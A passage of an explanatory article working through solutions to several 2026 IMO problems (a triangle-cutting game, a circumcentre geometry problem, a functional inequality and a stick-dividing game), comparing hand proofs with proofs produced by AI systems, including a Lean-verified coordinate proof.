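Problem 4 is a game between Shan-Yu and Mulan. Both know an angle $\theta$ between $0^\circ$ and $180^\circ$. Shan-Yu begins by making a paper triangle of any shape and size. If the triangle has an angle of exactly $\theta$, Mulan wins. Otherwise she cuts it in two along a straight line from a corner to a point on the opposite side. Shan-Yu throws away one of the two triangles, and they repeat the procedure with the other. The question is for which $\theta$ Mulan can win in finitely many steps, however Shan-Yu plays.

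She can force a win exactly when $\theta = 180^\circ/n$ for an integer $n \ge 2$, so the winning angles are $90^\circ$, $60^\circ$, $45^\circ$, $36^\circ$ and so on.

A cut affects the angles in a simple way. Call the triangle $ABC$, and write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for its angles as well. Suppose that Mulan cuts from $A$ to a point $P$ on the side $BC$, and let $x$ be the angle $BAP$. The two new triangles have these angles:

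- Triangle $ABP$ has $B$, $x$ and the angle $APB$.
- Triangle $APC$ has $C$, $A - x$ and the angle $APC$.

The two angles at $P$ lie along a straight line, so they add up to $180^\circ$. The angles of triangle $ABP$ also add up to $180^\circ$, so

$$\angle APC = 180^\circ - \angle APB = B + x.$$

In the same way, $\angle APB = C + (A - x)$.

### How Mulan wins when θ divides 180°

Suppose $180^\circ = n\theta$. Mulan can win from any triangle that has an angle $k\theta$, where $k$ is a positive integer. If $k$ is 1, she has already won. If $k$ is larger, she cuts through that corner and splits the angle into $\theta$ and $(k-1)\theta$. Shan-Yu must throw away the triangle with $\theta$ or lose at once, so he keeps the one with $(k-1)\theta$. Mulan repeats this until she reaches $\theta$, which takes at most $k - 1$ cuts.

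She now needs a way to get a multiple of $\theta$ from a triangle that has none. It is not enough to make one triangle with such an angle, because Shan-Yu would throw that one away. She needs a multiple in both triangles, and she can get this from the angles at $P$. If she makes the angle $APC$ equal to $p\theta$ for some integer $p$, the other angle at $P$ is

$$180^\circ - p\theta = n\theta - p\theta = (n-p)\theta,$$

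which is also a multiple. This step uses the condition that $\theta$ divides $180^\circ$.

We must still check that Mulan can make this cut. As $P$ moves along the side from $B$ to $C$, $x$ grows from $0^\circ$ to $A$, so the angle $APC = B + x$ takes every value strictly between $B$ and $B + A$. She needs one of these values to be a multiple of $\theta$.

If the triangle has an angle larger than $\theta$, she calls it $A$. The smallest multiple of $\theta$ above $B$ is at most $B + \theta$, which is less than $B + A$, so it lies in the range.

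If no angle of the triangle is larger than $\theta$, all three must be smaller, since Mulan would already have won if one equaled $\theta$. Their sum, $180^\circ = n\theta$, is then less than $3\theta$, so $n$ must be 2. This means $\theta$ is $90^\circ$ and all three angles are acute. Mulan cuts along an altitude, the line from a corner that meets the opposite side at a right angle, and wins at once because both new triangles have a $90^\circ$ angle.

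K2-Horizon-7B's proof is similar. It covers the triangles with no angle above $\theta$ by a general inequality and does not mention that they occur only for $\theta = 90^\circ$. Chen's solution begins with an altitude in every case, which leaves a right triangle whichever piece Shan-Yu keeps. If $n$ is at least 3, some multiple $k\theta$ is greater than $45^\circ$ and at most $90^\circ$. One acute angle of the right triangle is at most $45^\circ$, so Mulan can cut from the right angle and make the angles at $P$ equal to $k\theta$ and $(n-k)\theta$. The altitude may take her an extra move, but the proof then has to deal only with right triangles.

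Without the altitude, Mulan needs at most $n - 1$ cuts. One cut produces a multiple of $\theta$ no larger than $(n-1)\theta$, and she needs at most $n - 2$ more to reduce it to $\theta$. The bound in K2-Horizon-7B's solution is $n$, which is correct but one higher than necessary.

She can win much faster by splitting $k\theta$ into two multiples of $\theta$ that are as equal as possible. Whichever triangle Shan-Yu keeps, the multiple roughly halves. For $\theta = 1^\circ$, this reduces the limit from 179 cuts to nine. She only needs to win in a finite number of cuts, so the slower strategy is enough for a complete proof.

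### An example with θ = 60°

Let $\theta = 60^\circ$, so $n = 3$. If Shan-Yu starts with a right triangle that has a $30^\circ$ angle, the third angle is $60^\circ$ and Mulan wins without any cuts.

A right triangle with acute angles of $40^\circ$ and $50^\circ$ gives her more to do. Let $A = 90^\circ$, $B = 40^\circ$ and $C = 50^\circ$. The angle $APC$ can take any value between $40^\circ$ and $130^\circ$, so Mulan makes it $60^\circ$ by choosing $x = 20^\circ$. The new triangles are:

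- $ABP$, with angles of $40^\circ$, $20^\circ$ and $120^\circ$.
- $APC$, with angles of $50^\circ$, $70^\circ$ and $60^\circ$.

Shan-Yu has to throw away $APC$, because its $60^\circ$ angle would end the game. Mulan then bisects the $120^\circ$ angle of the triangle he keeps. Both pieces have a $60^\circ$ angle, so she wins after two cuts.

If $\theta$ is $45^\circ$, Mulan can win from the $30^\circ$ right triangle in two cuts. She first cuts along the altitude from the right angle, which leaves a $90^\circ$ angle in both pieces. She then bisects that angle to get $45^\circ$.

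### How Shan-Yu survives when θ does not divide 180°

Now suppose that $180^\circ$ is not a multiple of $\theta$. Chen calls an angle "safe" if it is not an integer multiple of $\theta$. Shan-Yu tries to keep a triangle whose three angles are all safe, so that none of them equals $\theta$.

He can start with an equilateral triangle, whose angles are all $60^\circ$. If $60^\circ$ were a multiple of $\theta$, then $3 \times 60^\circ = 180^\circ$ would be one too, which contradicts the assumption.

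He then has to show that he can always keep a safe triangle. Suppose that $ABC$ is safe and that Mulan's cut puts a multiple of $\theta$ in both new triangles. The multiples cannot be $B$ or $C$, since those angles have not changed. Triangle $ABP$ must therefore have its multiple at $x$ or $APB$, and triangle $APC$ must have its multiple at $A-x$ or $APC$. This leaves four combinations, and each leads to a contradiction because sums and differences of multiples of $\theta$ are also multiples:

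| Multiple in triangle $ABP$ | Multiple in triangle $APC$ | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $A - x$ | Their sum, $A$, is a multiple of $\theta$ |
| $x$ | $APC = B + x$ | Their difference, $B$, is a multiple of $\theta$ |
| $APB = C + (A-x)$ | $A - x$ | Their difference, $C$, is a multiple of $\theta$ |
| $APB$ | $APC$ | Their sum, $180^\circ$, is a multiple of $\theta$ |

The results for $A$, $B$ and $C$ are impossible because Shan-Yu's triangle was safe. The result for $180^\circ$ is impossible because of the assumption about $\theta$. So at least one of the new triangles is safe, and Shan-Yu keeps it. He can do this after every cut, so Mulan never wins.

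Only the last row of the table uses the condition on $180^\circ$. It describes the same cut that Mulan uses to win when $\theta$ divides $180^\circ$, which puts a multiple on each side of $P$. The other rows rule out every other way of putting a multiple in both triangles.

If $\theta = 50^\circ$, its multiples below $180^\circ$ are $50^\circ$, $100^\circ$ and $150^\circ$. Shan-Yu starts with an equilateral triangle. If Mulan makes the angle $APC$ equal to $100^\circ$, the other angle at $P$ is $80^\circ$, and the triangle on that side has angles of $60^\circ$, $40^\circ$ and $80^\circ$. None of these is a multiple of $50^\circ$, so Shan-Yu keeps that triangle.

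Shan-Yu's strategy resembles an invariant such as the gcd of the exponents in Problem 1, which stays the same whatever Confucius does. But the triangle stays safe only if Shan-Yu makes the right choice after each cut, so a proof for Problem 4 has to show that he always has such a choice.

K2-Horizon-7B proves this by going through the combinations one by one. Chen covers them with the remark that adding a safe angle and an unsafe one, or subtracting one from the other, always gives a safe angle. So if $x$ or $APB$ is unsafe, $A - x$ and $APC$ are both safe. The mathematics is the same, but the model's proof shows where it uses the condition on $180^\circ$, which Chen leaves to the reader.

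NVIDIA's system also found its proofs of both problems early, in the first round of drafting. Moshkov and colleagues report that both received full official marks.

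## Problems 2 and 5: a geometry proof and a pair of inequalities

Problems 2 and 5 are the middle problems of the first and second days. Problem 2 is the exam's only classical geometry problem, and Problem 5 asks for all functions that satisfy two linked inequalities.

As with Problems 1 and 4, no proof by Celia or dots-note-3.0 appears to be public. Chen's notes contain hand proofs of both results, and a system called MechGeo produced a computer-checked proof of Problem 2 by a very different method.

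### Problem 2: two equal distances

The problem starts with a triangle $ABC$. The points $M$ and $N$ are the midpoints of $AB$ and $AC$. In the official paper of the International Mathematical Olympiad, two more points satisfy these conditions:

- $K$ lies strictly inside triangle $BMC$ and strictly inside triangle $ABL$.
- $L$ lies strictly inside triangle $BNC$ and strictly inside triangle $AKC$.

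Three pairs of angles are also equal:

$$\angle KBA = \angle ACL,\qquad \angle LBK = \angle LNC,\qquad \angle LCK = \angle BMK.$$

Here $\angle KBA$ means the angle at $B$ between the lines to $K$ and $A$. Let $O$ be the circumcentre of triangle $AKL$, the centre of the circle through $A$, $K$ and $L$. Contestants must prove that $OM = ON$.

Chen requires only that $K$ lie inside the angle $LBA$ and $L$ inside the angle $ACK$, while the official problem places them inside the triangles $ABL$ and $AKC$. A point inside a triangle also lies inside each of its angles, so a proof of Chen's version also proves the official one.

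One example makes the many points easier to follow:

| Points | Description | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$, $C$ | Corners of the triangle | $(0,0)$, $(6,0)$, $(0,4)$ |
| $M$, $N$ | Midpoints of $AB$ and $AC$ | $(3,0)$, $(0,2)$ |
| $K$, $L$ | The two inner points | about $(4.47,\,0.77)$ and $(0.16,\,3.67)$ |
| $X$ | Where line $BK$ meets $AC$ | $(0,3)$ |
| $Y$ | Where line $CL$ meets $AB$ | $(2,0)$ |
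| $E$, $F$ | Midpoints of $BY$ and $CX$ | $(4,0)$, $(0,3.5)$ |
| $O$ | Circumcentre of $AKL$ | $(2,\,1.75)$ |

The three pairs of angles measure about $26.6^\circ$, $5.6^\circ$ and $27.5^\circ$. Both $OM^2$ and $ON^2$ equal 4.0625, as the problem states. The points $X$, $Y$, $E$ and $F$ are not in the problem, so a solver has to think of adding them.

### Turning the angles into circles

A quadrilateral is cyclic if its four corners lie on one circle. If $P$ and $Q$ lie on the same side of a line $RS$, then $P$, $Q$, $R$ and $S$ lie on one circle exactly when $\angle RPS = \angle RQS$. If $P$ and $Q$ lie on opposite sides, the two angles must instead add up to $180^\circ$.

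The points $X$ and $Y$ turn each condition of the problem into a circle:

- Since $X$ lies on line $BK$ and $Y$ on line $AB$, the angle $KBA$ is the same as $XBY$. Likewise, $ACL$ is the same as $XCY$. These two angles are equal, and $B$ and $C$ lie on the same side of line $XY$, so $B$, $C$, $X$ and $Y$ lie on one circle.
- The condition $\angle LBK = \angle LNC$ puts $B$, $L$, $N$ and $X$ on a circle, which Chen calls $\omega_B$.
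- The condition $\angle LCK = \angle BMK$ puts $C$, $K$, $M$ and $Y$ on a circle, $\omega_C$.

The last two steps depend on the order of the points, which the proof addresses later. The rest of the proof requires no further work with angles.

### The power of a point

The power of a point $P$ with respect to a circle with centre $O$ and radius $r$ is the number

$$OP^2 - r^2.$$

It is positive if $P$ lies outside the circle, zero if $P$ lies on it and negative if $P$ lies inside. If any line through $P$ meets the circle at $Q$ and $Q'$, then the product $PQ \cdot PQ'$ equals the power of $P$, by the power of a point theorem.

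This holds with signed lengths, so the product is positive when $Q$ and $Q'$ lie in the same direction from $P$ and negative when $P$ lies between them. For example, if a circle has radius 5 and $P$ is 3 units from its centre, the power of $P$ is $9 - 25 = -16$. The line through $P$ and the centre meets the circle at distances 2 and 8 from $P$ in opposite directions, so the product is $-16$. The perpendicular line through $P$ meets the circle at distance 4 on each side, which also gives $-16$.

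Apply the theorem to $A$ and the circle through $B$, $C$, $X$ and $Y$. Line $AB$ meets this circle at $B$ and $Y$, and line $AC$ meets it at $C$ and $X$. Therefore

$$AB\cdot AY = AC\cdot AX. \tag{1}$$

In the example, both products are 12. This equation contains everything the proof needs from the first angle condition.

### The circle through A, K and L

The central claim is that the circle through $A$, $K$ and $L$ also passes through $E$ and $F$, the midpoints of $BY$ and $CX$. The proof starts with the circle through $A$, $E$ and $F$ and shows that $K$ and $L$ lie on it.

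There is a useful fact about points that have the same power with respect to two circles. In coordinates, the power of $(x,y)$ with respect to a circle with centre $(a,b)$ is

$$(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 - r^2.$$

Subtracting the same expression for a second circle cancels the $x^2$ and $y^2$ terms, so the difference of the two powers is linear in $x$ and $y$. If it is zero at two points, it is zero everywhere on the line through them.

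Take the circles $AEF$ and $\omega_C$. The points $B$ and $X$ have equal powers with respect to both.

For $B$, the calculation takes one line. Line $AB$ meets $\omega_C$ at $M$ and $Y$, and it meets circle $AEF$ at $A$ and $E$. Since $M$ is the midpoint of $BA$ and $E$ is the midpoint of $BY$,

$$BM\cdot BY = \tfrac12\, BA\cdot BY = BA\cdot BE.$$

For $X$, the proof first needs the second point where line $AC$ meets $\omega_C$. Call it $C'$. The power of $A$ with respect to $\omega_C$ is $AC\cdot AC'$ along line $AC$ and $AM\cdot AY$ along line $AB$, so equation (1) gives

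$$AC\cdot AC' = AM\cdot AY = \tfrac12\,AB\cdot AY = \tfrac12\,AC\cdot AX.$$

Hence $AC' = \tfrac12 AX$, and $C'$ is the midpoint of $AX$. The power of $X$ with respect to $\omega_C$ is then

$$XC\cdot XC' = XC\cdot \tfrac12\,XA = XF\cdot XA,$$

which is also its power with respect to circle $AEF$, because line $AC$ meets that circle at $A$ and $F$.

So every point of line $BX$ has the same power with respect to both circles. Since $K$ lies on both $BX$ and $\omega_C$, its power with respect to each circle is zero, so it also lies on circle $AEF$. The same argument with $B$ and $C$ exchanged, and $\omega_B$ in place of $\omega_C$, shows that $L$ lies on circle $AEF$.

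In the example, $B$ has power 12 with respect to both $\omega_C$ and circle $AEF$, and $X$ has power $-1.5$ with respect to both.

Chen, who credits the solution to Andrew Gu and Kevin Sun, reaches the same circle in a slightly longer way, using two extra points that the comparison of powers along a line doesn't need. He extends lines $BX$ and $CY$ until they meet $\omega_C$ and $\omega_B$ again, respectively, and shows that these two points also lie on circle $AEF$.

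### The last step

Circle $AEF$ passes through $A$, $K$ and $L$, so its centre is $O$. Let $r$ be its radius. The powers of $M$ and $N$ with respect to this circle are $OM^2 - r^2$ and $ON^2 - r^2$, so proving that they are equal proves that $OM = ON$.

Line $AB$ meets the circle at $A$ and $E$. Measured from $A$, the midpoint $E$ of $BY$ lies at the distance $\tfrac12(AB + AY)$, and $M$ lies at the distance $\tfrac12 AB$. So $ME = \tfrac12 AY$, in the direction away from $A$. The point $M$ lies between $A$ and $E$, and its power is

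$$-\,MA\cdot ME = -\tfrac12 AB\cdot\tfrac12 AY = -\tfrac14\,AB\cdot AY.$$

Similarly, $N$ has power $-\tfrac14\, AC\cdot AX$. The two powers are equal by equation (1), which completes the proof. In the example, both are $-3$.

### Why one diagram is not enough

A solver who draws a single figure may easily prove less than the problem asks. In the example, $X$ lies between $N$ and $C$, but $Y$ lies between $A$ and $M$. This difference affects both $\omega_B$ and $\omega_C$.

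For $\omega_B$, the point $X$ lies on the same side of $N$ as $C$, so $\angle LNX = \angle LNC = \angle LBX$. Since $B$ and $N$ lie on the same side of line $LX$, the test for equal angles applies. For $\omega_C$, the point $Y$ lies on the other side of $M$ from $B$, so $\angle YMK = 180^\circ - \angle BMK$. Since $C$ and $M$ lie on opposite sides of line $YK$, the solver needs the other test, in which the angles add up to $180^\circ$.

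Swapping the names of $B$ and $C$, of $M$ and $N$, and of $K$ and $L$ in the example also swaps the two cases, so each circle can arise in either way. An intermediate case can occur in an equilateral triangle, when $K$ lies on line $BN$ and $L$ on line $CM$, so that $X = N$ and $Y = M$. The four points meant to lie on $\omega_B$ are then only three, and the circle touches line $AC$ at $N$.

A proof that treats only one of these cases has a gap, even if the missing cases are nearly identical. The marking scheme for the problem is not public, so it is unclear how many points a contestant lost for such a gap in 2026. Coordinators grade the proof as written, so a team leader has little basis to argue for more points if the contestant never mentions the other cases.

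Signed lengths remove most of this trouble. In the calculation for $B$, the equation $BM\cdot BY = BA\cdot BE$ holds whether $Y$ lies between $A$ and $M$ or between $M$ and $B$. It also holds when $Y$ and $M$ coincide, as in the equilateral example, where line $AB$ is tangent to $\omega_C$ and the left side becomes $BM^2$. The signs matter at $X$, which always lies inside both $\omega_C$ and circle $AEF$, so both of its products are negative. Chen introduces his sign convention because unsigned lengths would not distinguish a point inside a circle from one outside.

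Directed angles are a similar device. A directed angle measures how far one line must turn counterclockwise to become parallel to another, ignoring multiples of $180^\circ$. With directed angles, the two tests for four points on a circle become one. Chen writes in the preface to his notes that he typically uses directed angles without comment, to avoid awkward work with different configurations.

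The problem states its equalities for ordinary angles, and the position conditions ensure that they also hold for directed angles. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are in counterclockwise order. Because $K$ lies inside triangle $ABL$, the turn at $B$ from $L$ to $K$ is counterclockwise. Because $L$ lies inside triangle $BNC$, the turn at $N$ from $L$ to $C$ is also counterclockwise. In each of the other two pairs, the angles also turn in the same direction as each other. Without the position conditions, two equal angles could turn in opposite directions, and the circles might not exist.

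### A computer-checked proof with coordinates

*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that translates geometry problems into the language Lean and proves them there. The system was not an official contest entry. Its proof of Problem 2 uses coordinates throughout and does not use the points $X$, $Y$, $E$ and $F$.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the problem in a small geometry language, and a fixed set of rules converted this into a Lean statement. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a 569-line proof in about 82 minutes, and Lean accepted it.

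Up to a change of scale, the proof puts $A$ at the origin and $B$ on the horizontal axis:

$$B=(b,0),\quad C=(u,v),\quad K=(x,y),\quad L=(p,q).$$

Equal angles have equal tangents, and the tangent of an angle between two lines is a quotient of polynomials in the coordinates. For the first condition of the problem, these quotients are

$$\tan\angle KBA = \frac{y}{b-x},\qquad \tan\angle ACL = \frac{vp-uq}{u(u-p)+v(v-q)}.$$

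Cross-multiplying gives a polynomial equation,

$$y\,\bigl(u(u-p)+v(v-q)\bigr) = (b-x)(vp-uq).$$

The other two conditions become polynomial equations in the same way.

The conclusion needs the circumcentre. Write $O = (r,s)$, where $r$ is now a coordinate. Since $O$ is equally far from $A$ and $K$, and equally far from $A$ and $L$, it satisfies

$$2xr+2ys = x^2+y^2,\qquad 2pr+2qs = p^2+q^2.$$

These two linear equations determine $O$. The claim $OM = ON$ is a third linear equation,

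$$2(b-u)r - 2vs = \tfrac12\,(b^2-u^2-v^2).$$

Three linear equations in two unknowns usually have no common solution. These three have a common solution exactly when the determinant of the system, a polynomial $D$ in the coordinates of $B$, $C$, $K$ and $L$, is zero. The problem therefore reduces to checking algebraically whether the three angle equations imply $D = 0$.

The model's proof does not attack $D$ directly. It shows that

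$$v\,\bigl((x-b)^2+y^2\bigr)\,D = 0$$

by writing the left side as a sum of multiples of expressions that are already known to be zero. The factor $v$ is not zero, because $C$ does not lie on line $AB$. The bracket is the squared distance from $K$ to $B$, so it is not zero either. Only $D$ can be.

The multipliers in this sum are long and have no visible pattern, so a contestant could hardly find them by hand. Checking them is routine, since Lean only has to expand both sides and compare them. Shen and colleagues let their system call computer algebra programs to find such multipliers. When the system ran on a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it proved 73 of 231 test statements with computer algebra and only 29 without it.

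The model still had to deal with the trouble with diagrams when it used coordinates, because the Lean statement uses ordinary angles between $0^\circ$ and $180^\circ$, which do not record the direction of the turn. The proof has to show that the two angles in each pair turn the same way before it can replace angles with polynomial equations. This argument takes about 130 of the 569 lines and uses the same position conditions as the proof with circles.

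The formal statement also allows $K$ and $L$ to lie on the edges of their triangles, as long as certain triangles do not collapse into a line. This makes it slightly stronger than the official problem, so a proof of it also proves the official version.

Other problems in the same study show how easily people overlook conditions of this kind. The system translated 43 older IMO geometry problems into Lean, and 14 of the translations were false as stated. In a problem from 2007, the translation of "parallelogram" allowed all four corners to lie on one line, so the conclusion failed. Three experts also missed such cases. They judged 157 of 200 translated statements faithful to the originals, but the system found counterexamples to 22 of the 157. The first translation of Problem 2 of 2026 needed no repair.

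The Lean proof gives more certainty that the result is true than anything a contestant can write, but it is a much worse explanation, because nothing in it suggests why $M$ and $N$ should be equally far from $O$. The proof with circles shows that both distances depend on the product $AB\cdot AY = AC\cdot AX$.

### Problem 5: functions between two means

Problem 5 asks for all functions $f$ that take positive real numbers to positive real numbers and satisfy

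$$\sqrt{\frac{x^2+f(y)^2}{2}}\;\ge\;\frac{f(x)+y}{2}\;\ge\;\sqrt{x\,f(y)}$$

for all positive $x$ and $y$. The answer is $f(x) = x + c$ for any constant $c \ge 0$.

The expressions come from a standard chain of inequalities. For positive numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2+b^2}{2}}\;\ge\;\frac{a+b}{2}\;\ge\;\sqrt{ab}.$$

From left to right, these are the quadratic, arithmetic and geometric means. To compare them, we can square all three. The first square exceeds the second by $\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$, and the second exceeds the third by the same amount. This amount is never negative, so both inequalities hold, with equality only when $a = b$.

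In the problem, the outer expressions are the quadratic and geometric means of $x$ and $f(y)$. The middle one contains $f(x) + y$, where their arithmetic mean would contain $x + f(y)$. If $f(x) = x + c$, both sums equal $x + y + c$, and the inequalities become the standard chain with $a = x$ and $b = y + c$.

The constant $c$ cannot be negative, since $x + c$ would then be negative for small $x$. It can be zero, because $f(x) = x$ satisfies both inequalities. Chen prints the answer with $c > 0$, but this must be a slip, since his own proof treats $f(x) = x$ as a separate case.

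### Why both inequalities are necessary

The function $f(x) = 2x$ satisfies the right inequality. Written out, it says

$$\frac{2x+y}{2}\ge\sqrt{2xy},$$

which is the standard inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means of $2x$ and $y$.

The left inequality fails for the same function. With $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, the left side is $\sqrt{(4+4)/2} = 2$, but the middle is $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$. Since the right inequality holds for this function, a proof that used only that inequality could not rule the function out.

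### Repeated application gives equal steps

The proof begins with a substitution that makes the two outer expressions equal. The quadratic and geometric means of two numbers agree when the numbers are the same, so choose $y = t$ and $x = f(t)$. Both outer expressions become $f(t)$, and the middle one has no room left:

$$f(t)\;\ge\;\frac{f(f(t))+t}{2}\;\ge\;f(t).$$

The middle must equal $f(t)$, which gives

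$$f(f(t)) - f(t) = f(t) - t. \tag{2}$$

Applying $f$ a second time therefore adds the same amount as applying it once. Replace $t$ by $f(t)$ in equation (2), then by $f(f(t))$, and so on. The sequence

$$t,\quad f(t),\quad f(f(t)),\quad f(f(f(t))),\quad\dots$$

is an arithmetic progression, which means that each term exceeds the previous one by a fixed amount $d$. This $d$ cannot be negative, because the terms would eventually drop below zero and $f$ takes only positive values.

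The function $2x$ is already ruled out, because it produces $1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$, which is not an arithmetic progression. The difference $d = f(t) - t$ may still depend on the starting number $t$, so the remaining step is to show that it is the same for every $t$.

### Two positive differences must be equal

Suppose the progression from $x$ has difference $A$ and the progression from $y$ has difference $B$, with $0 < A < B$. Let $a = x + mA$ be a term of the first and $b = y + (n+1)B$ a term of the second, where $m$ and $n$ are nonnegative integers. Since $f$ takes each term to the next, $f(a) = a + A$ and $f(b - B) = b$.

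Apply the right inequality of the problem, with $a$ in place of $x$ and $b - B$ in place of $y$:

$$\frac{(a+A)+(b-B)}{2}\ge\sqrt{ab}.$$

Multiply by 2 and rearrange:

$$a+b-2\sqrt{ab}\;\ge\;B-A,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\left(\sqrt a-\sqrt b\right)^2\ge B-A.$$

For every choice of $m$ and $n$, the square roots of the two terms must therefore differ by at least $\sqrt{B-A}$, a fixed positive number.

It cannot, because square roots crowd together as numbers grow. The gap between the square roots of neighbouring terms in the first progression is

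$$\sqrt{a+A}-\sqrt a=\frac{A}{\sqrt{a+A}+\sqrt a},$$

which shrinks towards zero. Far enough along, the numbers $\sqrt a$ lie so close together that any large $\sqrt b$ falls between two of them, with less than $\sqrt{B-A}$ to either side. This contradicts the inequality, so $A$ cannot be smaller than $B$. By the same argument with the progressions exchanged, $B$ cannot be smaller than $A$.

For example, let one progression be $1, 2, 3, 4, \dots$ and the other $0.5, 2.5, 4.5, \dots$, so that $A = 1$ and $B = 2$. For $a = 3$ and $b = 2.5$, the right inequality requires $(4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25$ to be at least $\sqrt{7.5} \approx 2.74$, which is a contradiction.

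The argument fails if one of the differences is zero, because that progression then repeats a single number and its square roots never come near the large terms of the other progression. Fixed points, the numbers with $f(t) = t$, need a separate proof.

### Fixed points and shifted points cannot mix

If every positive number is a fixed point, then $f(x) = x$, which is one of the solutions. Otherwise some of the differences $f(t) - t$ are positive, and the positive ones all equal the same number $D$. So for each $t$, either $f(t) = t$ or $f(t) = t + D$. The proof has to rule out functions that fix some numbers and add $D$ to others.

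Suppose that $f(x) = x + D$ and $f(y) = y$. Then $x$ and $y$ must differ by more than $D$, and the reason depends on which is larger.

If $x > y$, the left inequality gives

$$\frac{x+D+y}{2}\le\sqrt{\frac{x^2+y^2}{2}}<x,$$

and so $x > y + D$.

If $x < y$, use the right inequality with $x$ and $y$ exchanged:

$$\sqrt{y(x+D)}\le\frac{y+x}{2}<y.$$

Squaring and dividing by $y$ gives $x + D < y$.

No fixed point can therefore lie within a distance $D$ of a shifted point. If $x$ is shifted, then so is every positive number within $D$ of $x$, then every positive number within $D$ of those, and so on. Because the positive numbers have no gaps, this reaches any given positive number after finitely many steps. A mixture of fixed and shifted points is therefore impossible, and $f(t) = t + D$ for all $t$ if even one point is shifted.

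For instance, let $D = 1$ and $f(5) = 6$. If 5.5 were a fixed point, the right inequality would fail, because $(5.5 + 5)/2 = 5.25$ is less than $\sqrt{5.5\times 6} \approx 5.74$. If 4.5 were a fixed point, the left inequality would fail, because $\sqrt{(25 + 20.25)/2} \approx 4.76$ is less than $(6 + 4.5)/2 = 5.25$.

### A proof with calculus

Chen also sketches a proof that avoids the long progressions and the separate treatment of fixed points. It keeps equation (2), in the form $f(f(x)) = 2f(x) - x$, and puts $f(x)$ in place of $x$ in both inequalities. Solving them for $f(y)$, with $h = y - x$, leaves $f(y)$ between two bounds:

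$$\sqrt{f(x)^2+2h\,f(x)+\frac{h^2}{2}}\;\le\; f(y)\;\le\; f(x)+h+\frac{h^2}{4f(x)}.$$

For small $h$, both bounds differ from $f(x) + h$ by at most a constant times $h^2$. For example, if $f(x) = 3$ and $h = 0.1$, $f(y)$ must lie between about 3.0992 and 3.1008. The change in $f$ divided by $h$ therefore approaches 1 as $h$ shrinks to zero, so $f$ has derivative 1 everywhere and $f(x) - x$ is constant. This proof uses fewer ideas than the first, but a contestant would have to justify the square root estimate carefully, and Chen only outlines that step.

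### NVIDIA's search on the two problems

NVIDIA's contest entry earned full official marks on both problems but needed far more computation for Problem 2, which suggests it may be the harder of the two for an AI system. According to Moshkov and colleagues, the entry had its proof of Problem 5 after the first round and about 36 million generated tokens. Problem 2 took a second round and about 227 million tokens. Problem 1 had needed fewer than 6 million.

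The 384 first drafts of Problem 2 may well have included a correct proof, even though the system went on to a second round. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 model judgments gave it full marks. In a later test on other, mostly difficult problems, that rule rejected about 81% of the proofs that a separate jury of models considered correct. The strict rule required more computing time, but it accepted only about 1% of the incorrect proofs in that test.

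## Problem 3: dividing a stick between two players

Problem 3, the last problem of the first day, is a game in which two players cut up a stick and share the pieces. The solution needs little more than adding, halving and counting, but at least half of the contestants scored 0 on the problem, according to the median scores in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post by Cline, a maker of AI coding tools.

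### The game and the answer

In the official Olympiad paper, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu want to divide a stick of length 1. Liu marks at most $n$ points on it, and then Xiang marks at most $n$ other points. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing a piece, with Liu going first. Each player wants the total length of their pieces to be as large as possible. For each $n$, contestants must find the largest total length $c$ that Liu can guarantee.

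The answer is

$$c = \frac{2^n}{2^{n+1}-1},$$

which is $2/3$ for $n = 1$, $4/7$ for $n = 2$, $8/15$ for $n = 3$ and $16/31$ for $n = 4$. Liu can always get more than half of the stick, but his advantage shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. His best marks divide the stick in the ratio $1 : 2 : 4 : \dots : 2^n$.

To avoid fractions, let the stick have length $2^{n+1}-1$ instead of 1. Liu's best marks then leave lengths of $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^n$, and the claim is that he can guarantee $2^n$. A "segment" is a part of the stick between Liu's marks, ignoring Xiang's. A "piece" is what the players pick up after all the cuts.

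### The case n = 1

For $n = 1$ the stick has length 3, and each player may make one mark. Liu marks the point that leaves segments of 2 and 1. Xiang can reply in three ways:

- He makes no mark. Liu takes the piece of length 2.
- He marks the segment of length 1. Liu takes the 2 first and also gets the smaller part of the other segment, so he ends up with more than 2.
- He marks the segment of length 2, which splits it into $s$ and $t$ with $s \ge t$. Since $s + t = 2$, the pieces in order of length are $s$, 1 and $t$. Liu takes $s$, Xiang takes 1, and Liu takes $t$, for a total of exactly 2.

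Liu therefore gets at least 2 out of 3.

He cannot guarantee more. If he makes no mark, Xiang halves the stick and each player gets 1.5. Otherwise Liu leaves segments $a \ge b$ with $a + b = 3$. If $a$ is at most 2, Xiang makes no mark, and Liu gets $a$. If $a$ is more than 2, then $b$ is less than 1, and Xiang halves $a$. Each half is longer than $b$, so Liu gets one half and $b$, which add up to

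$$\frac{a}{2}+b = \frac{3-b}{2}+b = \frac{3+b}{2} < 2.$$

Xiang can either set $a$ against $b$ or cancel $a$ by halving it, and the general proof combines these two methods.

### A line of play for n = 2

With two marks each, the stick has length 7 and Liu leaves segments of 1, 2 and 4. Suppose Xiang puts both his marks on the longest segment and cuts it into 2, 1 and 1. The pieces are now 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Liu takes a 2, Xiang takes the other 2, and Liu gets two of the three 1s. Liu ends up with 4 and Xiang with 3, so Liu has $4/7$ of the stick.

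Xiang cannot do better than this, and some cuts leave him with less. If he cuts the 4 into 3 and 1, and the 2 into 1.5 and 0.5, the pieces are 3, 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Liu then gets $3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5$.

### Why only the cutting matters

The game has two phases, marking and choosing. Choosing is simple because both players should always take the longest piece left. If the pieces have lengths $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge x_3 \ge \dots$, Liu gets $x_1 + x_3 + x_5 + \dots$ and Xiang gets $x_2 + x_4 + \dots$.

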